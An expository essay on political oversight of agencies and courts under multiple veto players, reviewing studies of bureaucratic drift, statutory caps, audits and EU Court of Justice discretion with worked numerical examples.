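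This is a problem for the basic model, in which an overseer always blocks a change that makes it worse off. If governments are equally accommodating when others want to correct the Commission or the Court, those agents have less room to act than the governments' Pareto set suggests. However, recorded consensus does not prove that governments are accommodating. Tsebelis and Garrett describe governments checking informally whether a qualified majority existed, after which the minority often stopped objecting.

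It is therefore still unclear whether enlargement gave the Commission and the Court more discretion. Junge and colleagues' data include the first five years after 2004, but their finding is about gridlock in general, so it doesn't show how much of the Commission's activity was due to the new members.

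## Allow for controls other than reversal

So far the overseers have waited for the agent to decide and then tried to agree on a reversal. If they expect to disagree later, they can instead limit the agent before it starts. Some can also pressure the agent without the others' help. Either control could leave the agent with less room to act than the overseers' Pareto set suggests.

### Limits written into the law

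Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe *bureaucratic drift*, in which an agency uses its discretion to move policy away from what the House, Senate and president intended when they passed the law. Legislators can anticipate this drift, so an overseer that stands to lose from it will ask for safeguards before agreeing to the law.

Suppose a rule of 50 is in force, and the overseers at 30 and 60 are considering a law that would let the regulator that wants 90 set the rule. Each overseer values the regulator's expertise as much as a move of four points towards its own ideal point. Without limits, the regulator will set the rule at 60. That is ten points further from the ideal point of the overseer at 30, and the expertise makes up for only four, so this overseer rejects the law. But it would accept a cap of 54, and the overseer at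 60 would accept any cap of 46 or more. The regulator will set the rule at the cap, so any cap from 46 to 54 leaves both overseers at least as well off as before.

The overseer at 30 can insist on a cap because the regulator has no authority yet, and each overseer can veto the law that would grant it. If the law had passed without a cap and the regulator had moved to 60, the overseer at 60 would refuse to add a cap. An agent that already has broad authority is therefore much safer from this kind of control than one that still needs a law to grant it.

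A cap also needs someone to enforce it. If the regulator ignores the cap and sets the rule at 60, the overseer at 60 has no reason to help correct the breach. The cap then holds only if somebody else, such as a court, can enforce it without that overseer's consent. The Monkey Cage's *The oversight of too much oversight* (2013) recounts how Congress tried in the 1980s to end US aid to the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but Reagan administration officials devised a plan to keep funding them.

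If the regulator's expertise were worth ten points or more to the overseer at 30, that overseer would accept the law with no cap. Epstein and O'Halloran similarly argue that Congress delegates most where its own methods work worst. Their main example of Congress doing badly is the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which legislators wrote in great detail while trading favours. Four years later, Congress let the president change tariffs that earlier laws had fixed. Epstein and O'Halloran expect legislators to set the limits on an agency at the point where a little more freedom would do them as much harm as good.

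### Control through procedure

Legislators often don't know enough to write a sensible cap. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators can still control an agency by prescribing how it makes decisions. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) explains how this works. An agency that has to publish a proposal and invite comments must base its decision partly on information from interest groups. By choosing which groups have access, legislators can favour the ones that supported the law, which the literature calls "stacking the deck". The same groups also complain to legislators when the agency harms them, so legislators don't have to watch it constantly. Procedures also slow the agency down, giving politicians time to respond before the new policy takes hold.

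Time and information are not enough if the overseers are divided. Suppose both overseers learn from a complaint that the regulator is about to raise the rule from 50 to 60. The overseer who prefers 60 will be pleased and do nothing. Procedures help the overseer who prefers 30 only if they change what the regulator decides or give a court grounds to block the decision.

The evidence that they do this is mixed. Gersen cites a 1998 study by Balla of how the US Health Care Financing Administration handled public comments on a new system for paying doctors. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to help, which Balla took as evidence against deck-stacking. The study covered only one agency, but the existence of procedures is also weak evidence for the theory, since Congress may have wanted them for fairness or openness. Other critics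 cited by Gersen argue that advance control works when the coalition behind a law gives clear guidance, designs the procedures to last and can rely on the courts to enforce them. Overseers who are divided when they write the law will find it hard to give clear guidance.

Limits set in advance also have a drawback, because they stop the agency from using what it knows or later learns. Legislators therefore have more reason to restrict an agency beforehand when reversing its decisions requires the consent of many overseers than when they can easily correct it afterwards.

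### The United States and Britain

The best-known challenge to the veto player argument rests on this point. In *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, Moe and Caldwell (1994) compare presidential and parliamentary systems, using the United States and Britain as models. In Tsebelis's summary, the American system produces extremely detailed laws and procedures that reduce agencies' autonomy, while the British system produces fewer rules and more independent agencies. The veto player argument seems to predict the opposite, because Britain usually has one veto player and the United States has three.

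Moe's comparison of American and British lawmaking in *Power and Political Institutions* helps explain the claim. In the United States, opponents can block a bill at so many points that a fairly weak coalition can protect an agency from formal change, even if it took a strong one to create it. Whatever the creators write into the law is therefore worth writing down, because it is likely to last, whereas in Britain the next government can repeal it.

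Tsebelis replies that the contradiction is only apparent. A single governing party doesn't need detailed laws, because it can instruct its agencies through ministerial decisions, and it gains little by writing procedures that its successor can discard. Several veto players have a better reason to write their bargain into law, but they have to agree on the details. If they disagree about procedure as well as policy, they may pass only a general law and leave the agency wide leeway.

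The part of this reply about Britain is convincing. Suppose the law doesn't specify how strict the rule should be, but the governing party's ideal point is 50 and the party will reverse any other choice. The agency then has no discretion in the sense used here. An American agency whose law allows anything from 40 to 54 has 14 points of discretion, even though its law is much more restrictive.

The part about several veto players is less satisfying because it allows for both detailed and general laws. Unless the analyst measures the veto players' disagreement separately, almost any statute will fit, which is Ganghof's complaint again. When overseers disagree about policy, the one that expects to lose also has a stronger reason to demand limits. In the example, the overseers should pass a law without a cap only if both want the regulator's expertise enough to accept an outcome of 60, or if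 each expects to benefit because they disagree about what the regulator will do.

Tsebelis and Garrett give a similar answer for the European Union. They accept that governments may want to restrict the Commission in advance, but point out that restrictions are harder to agree on unanimously than by majority. They conclude that a unanimity rule gives the Commission more discretion whether governments correct its decisions afterward or restrict it beforehand. This argument works for restrictions on powers the Commission already has, but less well for new laws, because under unanimity any government can refuse to pass a law unless it includes the restrictions it wants.

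Tsebelis and Garrett's figures suggest that governments seldom used one of the strongest restrictions available. About 80 per cent of EU laws from 1987 to 1995 set up no committee of national representatives to review how the Commission carried them out. Many of the committees that existed could only advise. Those that could refer a measure back to the governments covered just over 10 per cent of laws, and even then it took a qualified majority to overturn the Commission. These figures leave out limits in the text of the laws themselves, so they can't show how tightly the governments bound the Commission overall.

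### What legislators write when they are divided

Epstein and O'Halloran measured such limits in major US laws passed after the Second World War. They took the share of a law's provisions that gave authority to the executive and reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits and reporting requirements. A law that delegated authority in 40 per cent of its provisions and used seven of the 14 kinds of constraint would score 20 per cent. They found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party.

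Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, model a law as an upper limit on what a bureaucrat may do, like the cap in the example. They measured how restrictive real laws were by counting words, assuming that a longer law on the same subject leaves the agency less to decide. In US states where legislators had the resources to write longer laws, divided government led them to do so on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. States whose legislatures could veto agencies' rules tended to have less detailed laws, which fits the idea that legislators restrict agencies less when they can correct them later.

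Both studies support the claim that conflict leads to tighter laws. But divided government also affects whether Congress trusts the agency, because the president chooses the people who run it. If Congress is at 30 and a president at 60 succeeds one at 35, the new president may also replace an agency head who wants 35 with one who wants 90. Congress would then want tighter limits even if it could reverse the agency alone. The studies also measure what laws permit, which can differ from how much freedom an agency has in practice. An agency with a strict law and divided overseers may still have more freedom than one with a loose law and a single overseer who can correct it at any time.

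In Volden's 2002 model of delegation, Congress and the president jointly grant an agency its discretion, as Gailmard (2009) notes in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*. This matters when preferences change after the law has passed. Suppose the law caps the rule at 54 and the overseer at 30 moves to 20. It now wants a lower cap, but the overseer at 60 refuses, so the old cap stays. A law may therefore be tight because of a conflict that ended years ago, or loose because the overseers agreed when it passed. This may be one reason why earlier studies had reached mixed results on whether Congress delegates more under unified government. Those mixed results are reported in a summary of Volden's article on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes.

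### Refusing to pass the law at all

Overseers who can't agree on limits could decline to legislate, leaving the agent nothing to carry out. An anonymous reviewer raised this objection with Tsebelis and Garrett, who answer that a law often exists already, in which case the agent will use whatever discretion it provides. Where there is no law, they think refusing to pass one would usually be an overreaction, because laws last a long time and different officials will carry them out.

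The example shows how this could work. Suppose the regulator will want 90 in two years out of three and 20 in the third. Without a cap, it will set the rule at 60 in the first two years and at 30 in the third. The overseer at 30 will be 20 points from its ideal on average, and the overseer at 60 will be 10 points away. These are the same distances as under the old rule of 50, and both overseers also gain the regulator's expertise. They will therefore pass the law without a cap, although the overseer at 30 would have refused if the regulator always wanted 90. (This assumes that they don't mind swings in policy.)

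Tsebelis and Garrett's answer is weaker when an agency's leanings are stable and its overseers know them. It also doesn't help an agent that has nothing to do without new laws, as the Commission's experience before 1987 showed. Both objections apply less to courts. Tsebelis and Garrett say they concern bureaucrats' discretion, not the interpretation of laws.

### Why divided overseers may want a free agency

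So far, the overseers have tolerated the agency's freedom in order to get its expertise. Callander and Krehbiel show that overseers may want the agency to be free even if it knows no more than they do, because drift changes what a fixed rule achieves.

The model has two periods. In the first period, the outcome equals the rule. Before the second, a shock raises or lowers the outcome by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and everyone sees the shock before deciding how to respond. An overseer's loss in each period is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, so one large miss is worse for it than two misses half the size.

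Suppose the overseers are at 30 and 60, the law fixes the rule at 45, and the shock is 10 points in either direction. The outcome is 45 in the first period and either 35 or 55 in the second. All three outcomes lie in the overseers' Pareto set, so the overseers never agree to change the rule. The overseer at 30 loses 15², or 225, in the first period. In the second it loses either 5² or 25², for an average of 325. Its expected total loss is 550, and by symmetry so is the other overseer's.

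Now suppose they give full control to an agency that wants 46. It adjusts the rule to cancel the shock, so the outcome is 46 in both periods. The overseer at 30 loses 16² twice, or 512, and the overseer at 60 loses 14² twice, or 392. Both are better off, although the overseer at 30 would have refused to raise the fixed rule from 45 to 46:

| Arrangement | Expected loss of the overseer at 30 | Expected loss of the overseer at 60 |
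|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of 45 | 550 | 550 |
| Fixed rule of 46 | 612 | 492 |
| Agency that wants 46, with no limits | 512 | 392 |
| Agency that wants 46, with the rule capped at 47.4 | 411 | 550 |

More generally, let x be an overseer's ideal point, s the fixed rule, g the size of the shock and a the agency's ideal point. The overseer expects to lose 2(s − x)² + g² under the fixed rule and 2(a − x)² under the agency, so it accepts the agency if the distance from a to x is no more than the square root of (s − x)² + g²/2. In the example this maximum distance is about 16.6 for each overseer, so both will accept any agency whose ideal point is between about 43.4 and 46.6.

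The overseers can't get the same benefit by promising to adjust the rule themselves, because neither can credibly promise to act against its own interest in the second period. If the shock raises the outcome to 55, the overseer at 60 will refuse to lower the rule. If the shock reduces the outcome to 35, the overseer at 30 will refuse to raise the rule. The agency can adjust the rule because the overseers can't agree to stop it either. After an upward shock, the overseer at 60 would like to keep the outcome at 55, but the overseer at 30 won't help it overrule the agency.

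In the last row of the table, the overseer at 30 writes the bill and can add a limit. With a cap of 47.4, the agency can still cancel an upward shock, but after a downward shock it can only bring the outcome up to 37.4. The overseer at 60 is then no better off than under the fixed rule and only just accepts, while the overseer at 30 does much better. The two overseers' combined loss rises from 904 to 961. The bill's author can therefore gain from the prospect of swings at the others' expense.

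The author would do better still with an agency that didn't need a cap. An agency that wants 43.4 and has no limits would leave the overseer at 60 with the same loss of about 550, but would cut the loss of the overseer at 30 to about 360. Callander and Krehbiel prove a similar result for a bill written by the legislator in the middle. If that legislator is far enough to one side of the existing rule, the best agency is the most favourable one that the opposing pivot would accept without limits, even if other agencies are closer to the legislator's views.

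However, the overseers will leave only a small range of agencies completely free, about three points wide in the example. An uncapped agency that wanted 90 would keep the outcome at 60, giving the overseer at 30 a total loss of 1,800, so that overseer would never agree to it. The result also depends on the overseers' dislike of swings. If their losses equalled plain distance, the overseer at 30 would lose an average of 15 points per period under the fixed rule and 16 under the agency that wants 46, so it would refuse to delegate.

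### Pressure that one overseer can apply alone

Overseers have other ways to influence an agent, and some don't require anyone else's consent. A congressional committee can call an agency's head to a hearing and embarrass them in public. Gailmard, drawing on earlier studies of US administrators, argues that agency heads dread this embarrassment partly because it makes their staff harder to manage and damages the agency's relations with others.

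Suppose the regulator dislikes a hearing as much as having the rule eight points further from its ideal, and the overseer at 30 threatens to hold one unless the rule is 53 or lower. A rule of 60 is 30 points from the regulator's ideal, and the hearing would make it as bad as a rule 38 points away. A rule of 53 is 37 points away and avoids the hearing, so the regulator gives way, even though the overseers could never have agreed to reverse a rule of 60.

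If the overseer at 60 can also hold hearings, it can threaten to hold one unless the rule stays at 60. Setting the rule at 53 would be as bad for the regulator as a rule 45 points from its ideal, so the regulator keeps the rule at 60 and puts up with the hearing from the overseer at 30. The outcome here depends on how much pressure comes from each side.

A third overseer at 40 would make no difference to reversal, because the other two absorb it. But if it can hold hearings and joins the overseer at 30 in pressing for a lower rule, setting the rule at 60 would bring the regulator two hearings, which would be as bad as being 46 points from its ideal. The regulator would rather set the rule at 45 and avoid both hearings, provided the overseer at 60 applies no pressure. An analyst who leaves out an absorbed veto player can therefore miss an important influence on the agent.

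Budgets and appointments give a single overseer less independent power than hearings do, though this depends on what happens when overseers disagree. Gailmard points out that a legislature gives an agency only one budget, so one committee can't set its own. But if the money runs out each year unless every overseer approves more, each can threaten to withhold consent. The same applies when an official's term is ending and reappointment requires several overseers' approval. In both cases, the power to veto renewal narrows the agent's room to act. In the EU, governments appoint commissioners and judges to renewable terms but can't dismiss them for unwelcome decisions. Tsebelis and Garrett doubt that the threat of losing reappointment has constrained them much.

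A government can also refuse to comply with a court ruling, and it needs no other government's consent to do so. Tsebelis and Garrett cite Kilroy's finding that the EU's Court of Justice tended not to rule against the stated positions of certain coalitions of governments. A court that expects defiance may therefore stop well short of rulings that the governments could agree to overturn.

One overseer's control can also benefit another. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models a legislature that gives authority to an agency whose rules the executive can review and change. The agency has reason to propose rules that the executive will leave alone, and the legislature may prefer these to the rules the agency would have made without review. A legislature may therefore welcome review by an executive it disagrees with.

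### When overseers leave the monitoring to each other

Before an overseer can press an agent to change course, it often has to find out what the agent is doing. Gailmard shows that having several overseers can weaken this kind of control even if they all want the same thing from the agent. In the model, an agency carries out a project for two legislative committees. It knows how much the project should cost, but the committees see only the total bill, so they can't tell an expensive project from a wasteful agency. Either committee can pay for an audit, which may reveal what the project should have cost, and both learn the result.

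In a simplified version, learning the truth is worth 10 to each committee, and an audit costs 6 and succeeds half the time. Neither committee will pay for an audit alone, because its own average benefit is only 5. The two committees' combined average benefit is 10, so a single overseer with both committees' interests would order the audit. The agency gets away with more because it has two overseers, even though they agree completely about what it should do.

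Better audits can make this worse. Suppose an audit costs 2.4 and succeeds 55 per cent of the time. If one committee audits, a second audit is still worth just under 2.5 to the other, so both audit and they learn the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If the success rate rises to 65 per cent, a second audit is worth less than 2.3, so one committee stops auditing and relies on the other. They then learn the truth only 65 per cent of the time, and their combined gain, net of audit costs, falls from about 11.2 to 10.6.

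In the veto player argument, the agent gains when its overseers disagree about what it should do. In Gailmard's model, it gains because each overseer would rather leave the work of oversight to another, so adding overseers can reduce control even if they have identical ideal points. Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 US federal executives during the 2007–2009 Congress about the relative influence of Congress and the president.

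Free-riding is less of a problem if the overseer that does the work gets something the others can't share. Gailmard gives the example of a legislator who wins votes and news coverage by campaigning against government waste. If that private reward exceeds the cost of an audit, every committee will investigate, and adding a committee increases scrutiny. Separate overseers are therefore most likely to narrow an agent's room to act if each can investigate and punish the agent on its own, each gains personally from doing so, and most of them want to move the agent in the same direction.

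Intelligence agencies meet these conditions poorly. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, observes that scandals in US intelligence regularly lead to calls for more oversight bodies, and argues that adding them makes oversight less effective. Overseers neglect their duties, and agencies can turn to whichever one is most likely to give them what they want. Secrecy probably adds to the problem, since legislators can win little public credit for investigations that must stay classified.

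## Check the prediction against courts

Courts are a good test of the argument because legislators control judges mainly by agreeing to reverse their rulings. They usually can't dismiss a judge over a ruling they dislike.

The argument predicts that judges will stray further from what legislators want when a new law has to clear more vetoes or when the veto players are further apart. As with other agents, this applies only to a court whose preferred policy lies outside the veto players' Pareto set. Researchers seldom know what judges want, so a test that pools all courts should find a smaller effect than the model predicts for courts with preferences outside the set.

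### Comparisons across countries

Cooter and Ginsburg (1996) made an early cross-country test in *Comparative judicial discretion*. They argued that judges have more freedom in interpreting statutes when the legislature is less likely to repeal their decisions. One of their measures was the number of vetoes a bill must clear. In *Comparative Judicial Daring* (1997), they added political factors to the model and reported that it helped explain the differences between countries. Such a comparison can't easily separate the effect of vetoes from that of legal tradition, which also varies by country.

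Tsebelis extends the test from statutes to constitutions in *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, a chapter of *Changing the Rules* (2025). If a court strikes down a law as unconstitutional, legislators have to amend the constitution to reverse the ruling. An amendment usually needs the consent of more actors than an ordinary law does. Courts should therefore have more discretion where the constitution is more *rigid*, meaning harder to amend.

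The sample covers rulings from 2003 by the highest constitutional courts of 30 democracies. Tsebelis counted only rulings on measures adopted by a government still in office, and calculated the share of those measures that each court struck down. The index of rigidity runs from 0.5 for Israel to about 1.5 for the United States. An increase of one point, which is almost the whole range, goes with a rise of 46 percentage points in the share of measures struck down (p = 0.038).

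However, many countries contributed only a few rulings. Canada's rate of 100 per cent comes from one ruling, as does Israel's rate of zero, and the United States supplied three. Tsebelis publishes the counts, so we can see what happens without the smallest samples:

| Countries included | Average share struck down, rigidity below 1 | Average share struck down, rigidity above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 36% | 56% |
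| The 20 with at least 10 rulings | 37% | 53% |
| The 12 with at least 50 rulings | 35% | 30% |

The gap remains when we drop the countries with fewer than ten rulings, but it disappears among the 12 countries with the most. With only six countries on each side, a single country can change the result. Without Lithuania, whose court struck down 49 of 61 measures, the less rigid group in the last row would average 26 per cent, but that would still leave little of the original gap.

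Tsebelis also expected courts to differ more from each other where constitutions are rigid, because a court with wide discretion may or may not disagree with the government. The data show a difference in that direction, but it isn't significant (p = 0.27), which Tsebelis attributes to the small number of countries. Another test supported the idea that a court needs a rigid constitution to rule against the government often (p = 0.002). But Lithuania and Spain have indices of only about 0.7, and their courts struck down about four-fifths of the measures they reviewed. The only countries with indices below 0.65 are Israel, India and Colombia, and the data include only nine rulings from Israel and India combined.

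Studies within one country avoid the problem of differing legal traditions. Tsebelis cites Santoni and Zucchini, who found that disputes over the constitutionality of Italian laws became more frequent between 1956 and 1992, as the number of parties needed to amend the constitution grew. Ríos-Figueroa found that Mexico's Supreme Court was more likely to strike down the ruling party's legislation when power was more fragmented. These findings fit the prediction, but other things changed in both countries over the same years. Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett's comparison of the EU's Court of Justice before and after 1987 has the same weakness.

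Brown's 2022 study of US state supreme courts comes closer to the theory because it measures how far each court is from its legislature. Brown found that courts strike down more laws where the distance is greater, and fewer where the state amends its constitution often. But frequent amendment is only a rough sign that amendment is easy, since a state might also amend often in reaction to its court's rulings.

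### Independence is not the same as discretion

Tsebelis measures judicial independence by rulings against the sitting government. This measure can miss discretion, which is what a court could do without being reversed. A court with wide discretion may agree with the government and never rule against it, and would then score zero.

Governments can anticipate the court, which complicates the measure further. In the simplest version of Tsebelis's model, the government knows what the court will accept and passes only laws that will survive, so the court strikes down nothing, however much power it has. The court strikes down laws only when the government misjudges what the court will accept, or when the government wants to be seen fighting for a law it expects to lose. Tsebelis gives the example of a conservative government that restricts abortion to please its supporters.

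This makes the predicted relationship less certain. If amending the constitution becomes harder, the court has more freedom to strike down laws, but the government also has more reason to avoid passing laws the court might reject. The court could therefore strike down fewer laws even as its influence on policy grows.

Tsebelis excludes rulings against earlier governments because a court may overturn an old law to please the current one. In Bolivia, Nicaragua and elsewhere, courts removed limits on presidential terms so that the sitting president could run again. Rulings against the current government don't always show independence either. Helmke and Rosenbluth argue that judges sometimes make them to win favour with the government they expect next, though Tsebelis thinks such cases are a minority.

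Expert ratings, the usual alternative, are no clearer. An expert who sees a court agree with the government may call it deferential or timid, even if the judges agreed because they think the law is constitutional. Tsebelis also cites a finding that two measures meant to capture judges' autonomy had a correlation of only 0.15. A direct test of discretion would measure how far rulings move policy from what legislators want, which requires knowing legislators' preferences in each case.

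### Whether the EU Court follows governments' wishes

The EU's Court of Justice provides some of this information. When a national court asks it how to interpret EU law, any member government may submit written observations arguing for a particular answer. Researchers can then compare these positions with the ruling.

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, did this with a new dataset of the Court's rulings. They found that governments' positions had a systematic and substantial effect. The Court was more likely to rule for the plaintiff when most of the governments that submitted observations sided with the plaintiff. They attribute this to the threat that governments might override a ruling by changing the law, which requires them to act together, and the threat that they might refuse to comply, which does not.

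Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012) challenged this conclusion in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, arguing that the threat of override isn't credible. Carrubba and colleagues defended their account in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration*, published in the same issue.

Both sides of this debate can accept the veto player argument, but they disagree about the size of the Pareto set. Stone Sweet had earlier described the Court's discretion as "close to unlimited", because governments and the European Parliament want such different things that somebody will block nearly any override. That would make the Pareto set so wide that the Court can usually get what it wants. The observations should help settle the disagreement, because if the Court is almost always inside the set, governments' positions should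 make little difference to its rulings.

But rulings could follow governments' observations even if nobody could override the Court. Governments may submit observations mainly when they have a good legal case, or their arguments may persuade the judges.

Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, address this by accounting for the positions of the European Commission and the Court's advocate general, an official who gives a legal opinion before the judges rule. They still find a strong correlation between governments' positions and the Court's rulings. The pattern fits the threat of override, and legal merit doesn't fully explain it.

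These controls are useful, but controlling for the Commission's position could remove part of the effect the researchers want to find. The Commission normally has to propose a new law before governments can adopt it, so its position may indicate whether an override is possible as well as what the law means. König and Eschenwecker (2025), in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*, instead treat the Commission and the advocate general as possible influences in their own right, alongside the governments.

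Larsson's dissertation *Minoritarian Activism* (2016) states the veto player prediction most directly. It argues that the Court can move the EU against the wishes of most governments only if at least a minority supports it. The Court became powerful because governments disagreed on most of the important questions, and the risk of a backlash grows as they unite against it. Under qualified majority voting, a supportive minority protects the Court if it is large enough to block a new law.

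### Division may also make a court cautious

In *Judicious judging*, Hermansen and Šadl (2022) argue that division among governments has the opposite effect. A bold ruling during a political dispute may make the Court look partisan and damage its authority. It also leaves some governments more reluctant to comply.

They studied all 880 cases on the free movement of people that national courts referred to the EU Court between 1963 and 2017. They classed a ruling as broad if it extended EU powers into a new area, let people rely directly on a provision of EU law in national courts, or established a strong new legal doctrine. They measured how divided governments were by the spread in their attitudes to European integration, which they estimated from the governing parties' manifestos.

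When division rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the Court became 69 per cent more likely to assign a case to a larger group of judges. Hermansen and Šadl interpret this as an attempt to give the ruling more authority. With the same rise in division, the Court was 40 per cent less likely to rule broadly for a given number of judges. The overall fall was smaller, at 30 per cent, because larger groups rule broadly more often.

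If override were the main constraint, the Court should also have responded to the government whose vote decides whether the Council can pass a law. Hermansen and Šadl found no clear effect of that government's attitude to integration on how broadly the Court ruled. But the Court was somewhat more likely to rule broadly when a case involved the treaties, which are harder to amend than ordinary laws. This fits the veto player argument, though the estimate only just differs from zero.

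There are three reasons to be careful with the main result. General attitudes to integration may differ from what governments want in a particular case. Division over integration changes slowly and is the same for all cases decided at about the same time, so the 880 cases give far fewer than 880 independent comparisons. And a broad ruling may be close to what legislators want, since they might all welcome a clear general rule.

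Hermansen and Šadl also reanalysed 66 observations from the free-movement part of Carrubba and colleagues' data. They matched cases with the same number of government submissions and the same number of member states, and found that broad rulings were 23 percentage points less common when the submissions disagreed. Here they measured disagreement in the case itself, which answers one of these concerns, but the sample is small.

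The two predictions can both be right. Suppose two governments must agree to override a court that wants 90, and each will comply only with rulings within 20 points of its own ideal point. The court wants the highest ruling that will neither be reversed nor ignored:

| Governments' ideal points | Highest ruling safe from reversal | Highest ruling both will obey | What the court chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
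| 45 and 45 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| 40 and 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 35 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 30 and 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 and 65 | 65 | 45 | 45 |

As the governments move apart, the court at first gains because they can't agree to reverse its rulings. Past a certain point, it has to rule more cautiously because one of them won't obey. A study that covers only the upper rows will find that division frees the court, and one that covers only the lower rows will find that division constrains it. A study that fits a straight line through all five rows will find no effect.

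### How often governments override the EU Court

Larsson looked for overrides where they were most likely, in *Political and constitutional overrides*. From rulings made between 1997 and 2008, Larsson selected the 27 in which the Court extended EU law against the objections of governments with at least 30 per cent of the votes in the Council. New legislation changed the effect of seven:

| Ruling | What the Court decided | What legislators did |
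|---|---|---|
| *Grzelczyk* and *Bidar* | Students from other member states could claim certain financial support | Let governments refuse it to students without permanent residence |
| *Watts* | A patient's home country had to pay the full cost of hospital care abroad | Capped payment at the cost of care at home |
| *Laval* | Unions could not use industrial action to demand more than minimum pay for workers posted from abroad | Replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration" |
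| *Kreil* | Countries could not exclude women from the armed forces in general | Exempted the armed forces from later rules on age discrimination |
| *SECAP* | Italy could not automatically reject very low bids for public contracts | Let public bodies give more weight to social and environmental concerns |
| *Ninni-Orasche* | Even a very short job could give someone the rights of an EU worker | Generally required a year's work before someone could keep those rights after losing a job |

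Larsson counts only *Grzelczyk*, *Bidar* and *Watts* as full nullifications. *Kreil* is a much weaker case, because women could still join the armed forces and the new law only stopped similar reasoning from extending to age. Much of the dispute about how often overrides happen comes from different definitions of an override. Stone Sweet and Brunell count only nullifications, while the American literature that Larsson follows counts any law that materially changes a ruling's effect.

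None of the new laws reduced the Court's authority to decide cases. Larsson distinguishes such "constitutional" overrides, which would challenge the Court as an institution, from "political" ones, which change only a policy. A judge who cares about the Court's authority but not about student grants would have little reason to fear the overrides in the table.

The sample consists of the most contested rulings, so the proportion of seven in 27 can't be generalized to all rulings, but it does show that overrides are possible. After *Jaeger*, another of the 27 rulings, legislators considered an override, but the European Parliament vetoed it.

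Larsson's cases also weaken the claim that the Court is safe from ordinary legislation when it interprets the treaties. In several of them, the Court had relied directly on the treaties, yet an ordinary EU law changed the result. The Court could have struck down these laws for conflicting with the treaties, but it accepted those that came before it. Governments have also responded to rulings by amending the treaties. Larsson counts at least three such responses, including the protocol after *Barber*.

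### Why rare overrides settle little

As with agencies in the 1980s, we can't tell from an absence of reversals whether a court anticipates its overseers' reactions or happens to want what they will tolerate. Larsson and Naurin's emphasis on uncertainty matters here because judges who don't know how legislators will react can expect to misjudge them sometimes.

Suppose two legislators must agree to reverse a court whose ideal point is 90. The first legislator's ideal point is 30. The court knows only that the second's is between 50 and 70, with every position equally likely. If the court sets the rule above the second legislator's ideal point, the first makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that moves the rule as far below that point as the court had set it above.

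A ruling of 50 will certainly stand. A ruling of 60 will stand half the time, and in the other half legislators will bring it down to 50 on average, so its average result is 55. Any higher ruling has a lower average result, because reversal becomes more likely and more severe. The court therefore does best by choosing 60, despite the risk of reversal.

Judges may also dislike reversal itself, perhaps because it makes them look weak. This changes how often it happens:

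| The court | Its ruling | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 90 and cares only about the resulting policy | 60 | 1 in 2 |
| Wants 90 and minds a reversal as much as losing another 10 points | 55 | 1 in 4 |
| Wants 90 and minds a reversal as much as losing another 20 points | 50 | None |
| Wants 50 and ignores the legislators | 50 | None |
| Wants 90 and ignores the legislators | 90 | Certain |

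The threat of reversal affects the third court most and the fourth not at all, yet both choose 50 and neither is ever reversed. Rare reversals therefore don't show whether a court anticipates its overseers or ignores them, although frequent reversals would show that it can't predict them or doesn't care about them.

The example also shows why a court would want to read governments' observations. If the second legislator revealed its position, the court would choose exactly that point. The court would never be overridden, and its average result would rise from 55 to 60. Better information can therefore reduce overrides while giving the court more influence over policy.

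### The argument over the US Supreme Court

Jeffrey Segal's *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts* (1997) provides the best-known evidence against anticipation. Segal compared the votes of US Supreme Court justices with the preferences of Congress and concluded that the justices overwhelmingly vote for the policies they prefer, whether or not Congress might override them.

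Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Pablo Spiller later reanalyzed Segal's data using a statistical model that Spiller and Gely had developed in 1992. They concluded that the Court does adjust to Congress and the president, and that Segal's method had been biased against finding this. The two methods produced opposite results from the same votes, so the evidence depends heavily on how each method represents the constraint.

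The theory itself predicts that justices will follow their own preferences most of the time if the Court is usually inside the Pareto set. Suppose the Court is inside it in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year it wants 90 but the highest safe ruling is 60. If that limit had been 70, the tenth year's ruling would have been ten points higher, but the average over the decade would have risen by only one point. A study that estimates one average effect could easily miss this, even if the Court had responded fully whenever it needed to.

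The Court can also avoid a conflict by refusing to hear a case. Hermansen and Šadl cite Harvey and Friedman's 2009 finding that the justices systematically turned down cases in which following their own preferences would probably have led Congress to punish the Court. If so, the cases they hear are disproportionately those in which they can safely vote as they like. Their votes would look unconstrained because the threat of punishment had already affected which cases they chose.

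This doesn't prove Segal wrong. A justice may care more about stating the law correctly than about the final policy, and overriding a ruling takes Congress time and effort. But a study of votes alone can't establish that the justices ignore Congress.

### Designs that can separate anticipation from indifference

A better test would look at which governments a court responds to. Suppose again that seven governments sit at 1 to 7, the court wants 10, and a new law needs five votes. The court should choose 5. If an election moves the government at 5 to 5.5, the ruling should move to 5.5 too. If the government at 2 moves to 2.5, the ruling should stay at 5. A court trying to please the average government would respond equally to both changes, and one that followed only its own views would respond to neither. Elections are useful here because they can change a government's position for reasons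 unrelated to the court.

Researchers can also compare rulings by the same judges in the same period under different reversal rules. A court that wants more integration should go further when only a treaty amendment could undo its decision. But the court partly chooses whether to base a decision on a treaty or on an ordinary law, so researchers should sort cases by the question that the national court referred, which the judges did not choose. They would also need to measure what each ruling requires, as Hermansen and Šadl's measure of breadth begins to do, because a court can let a government win a case while setting a principle that the government dislikes.

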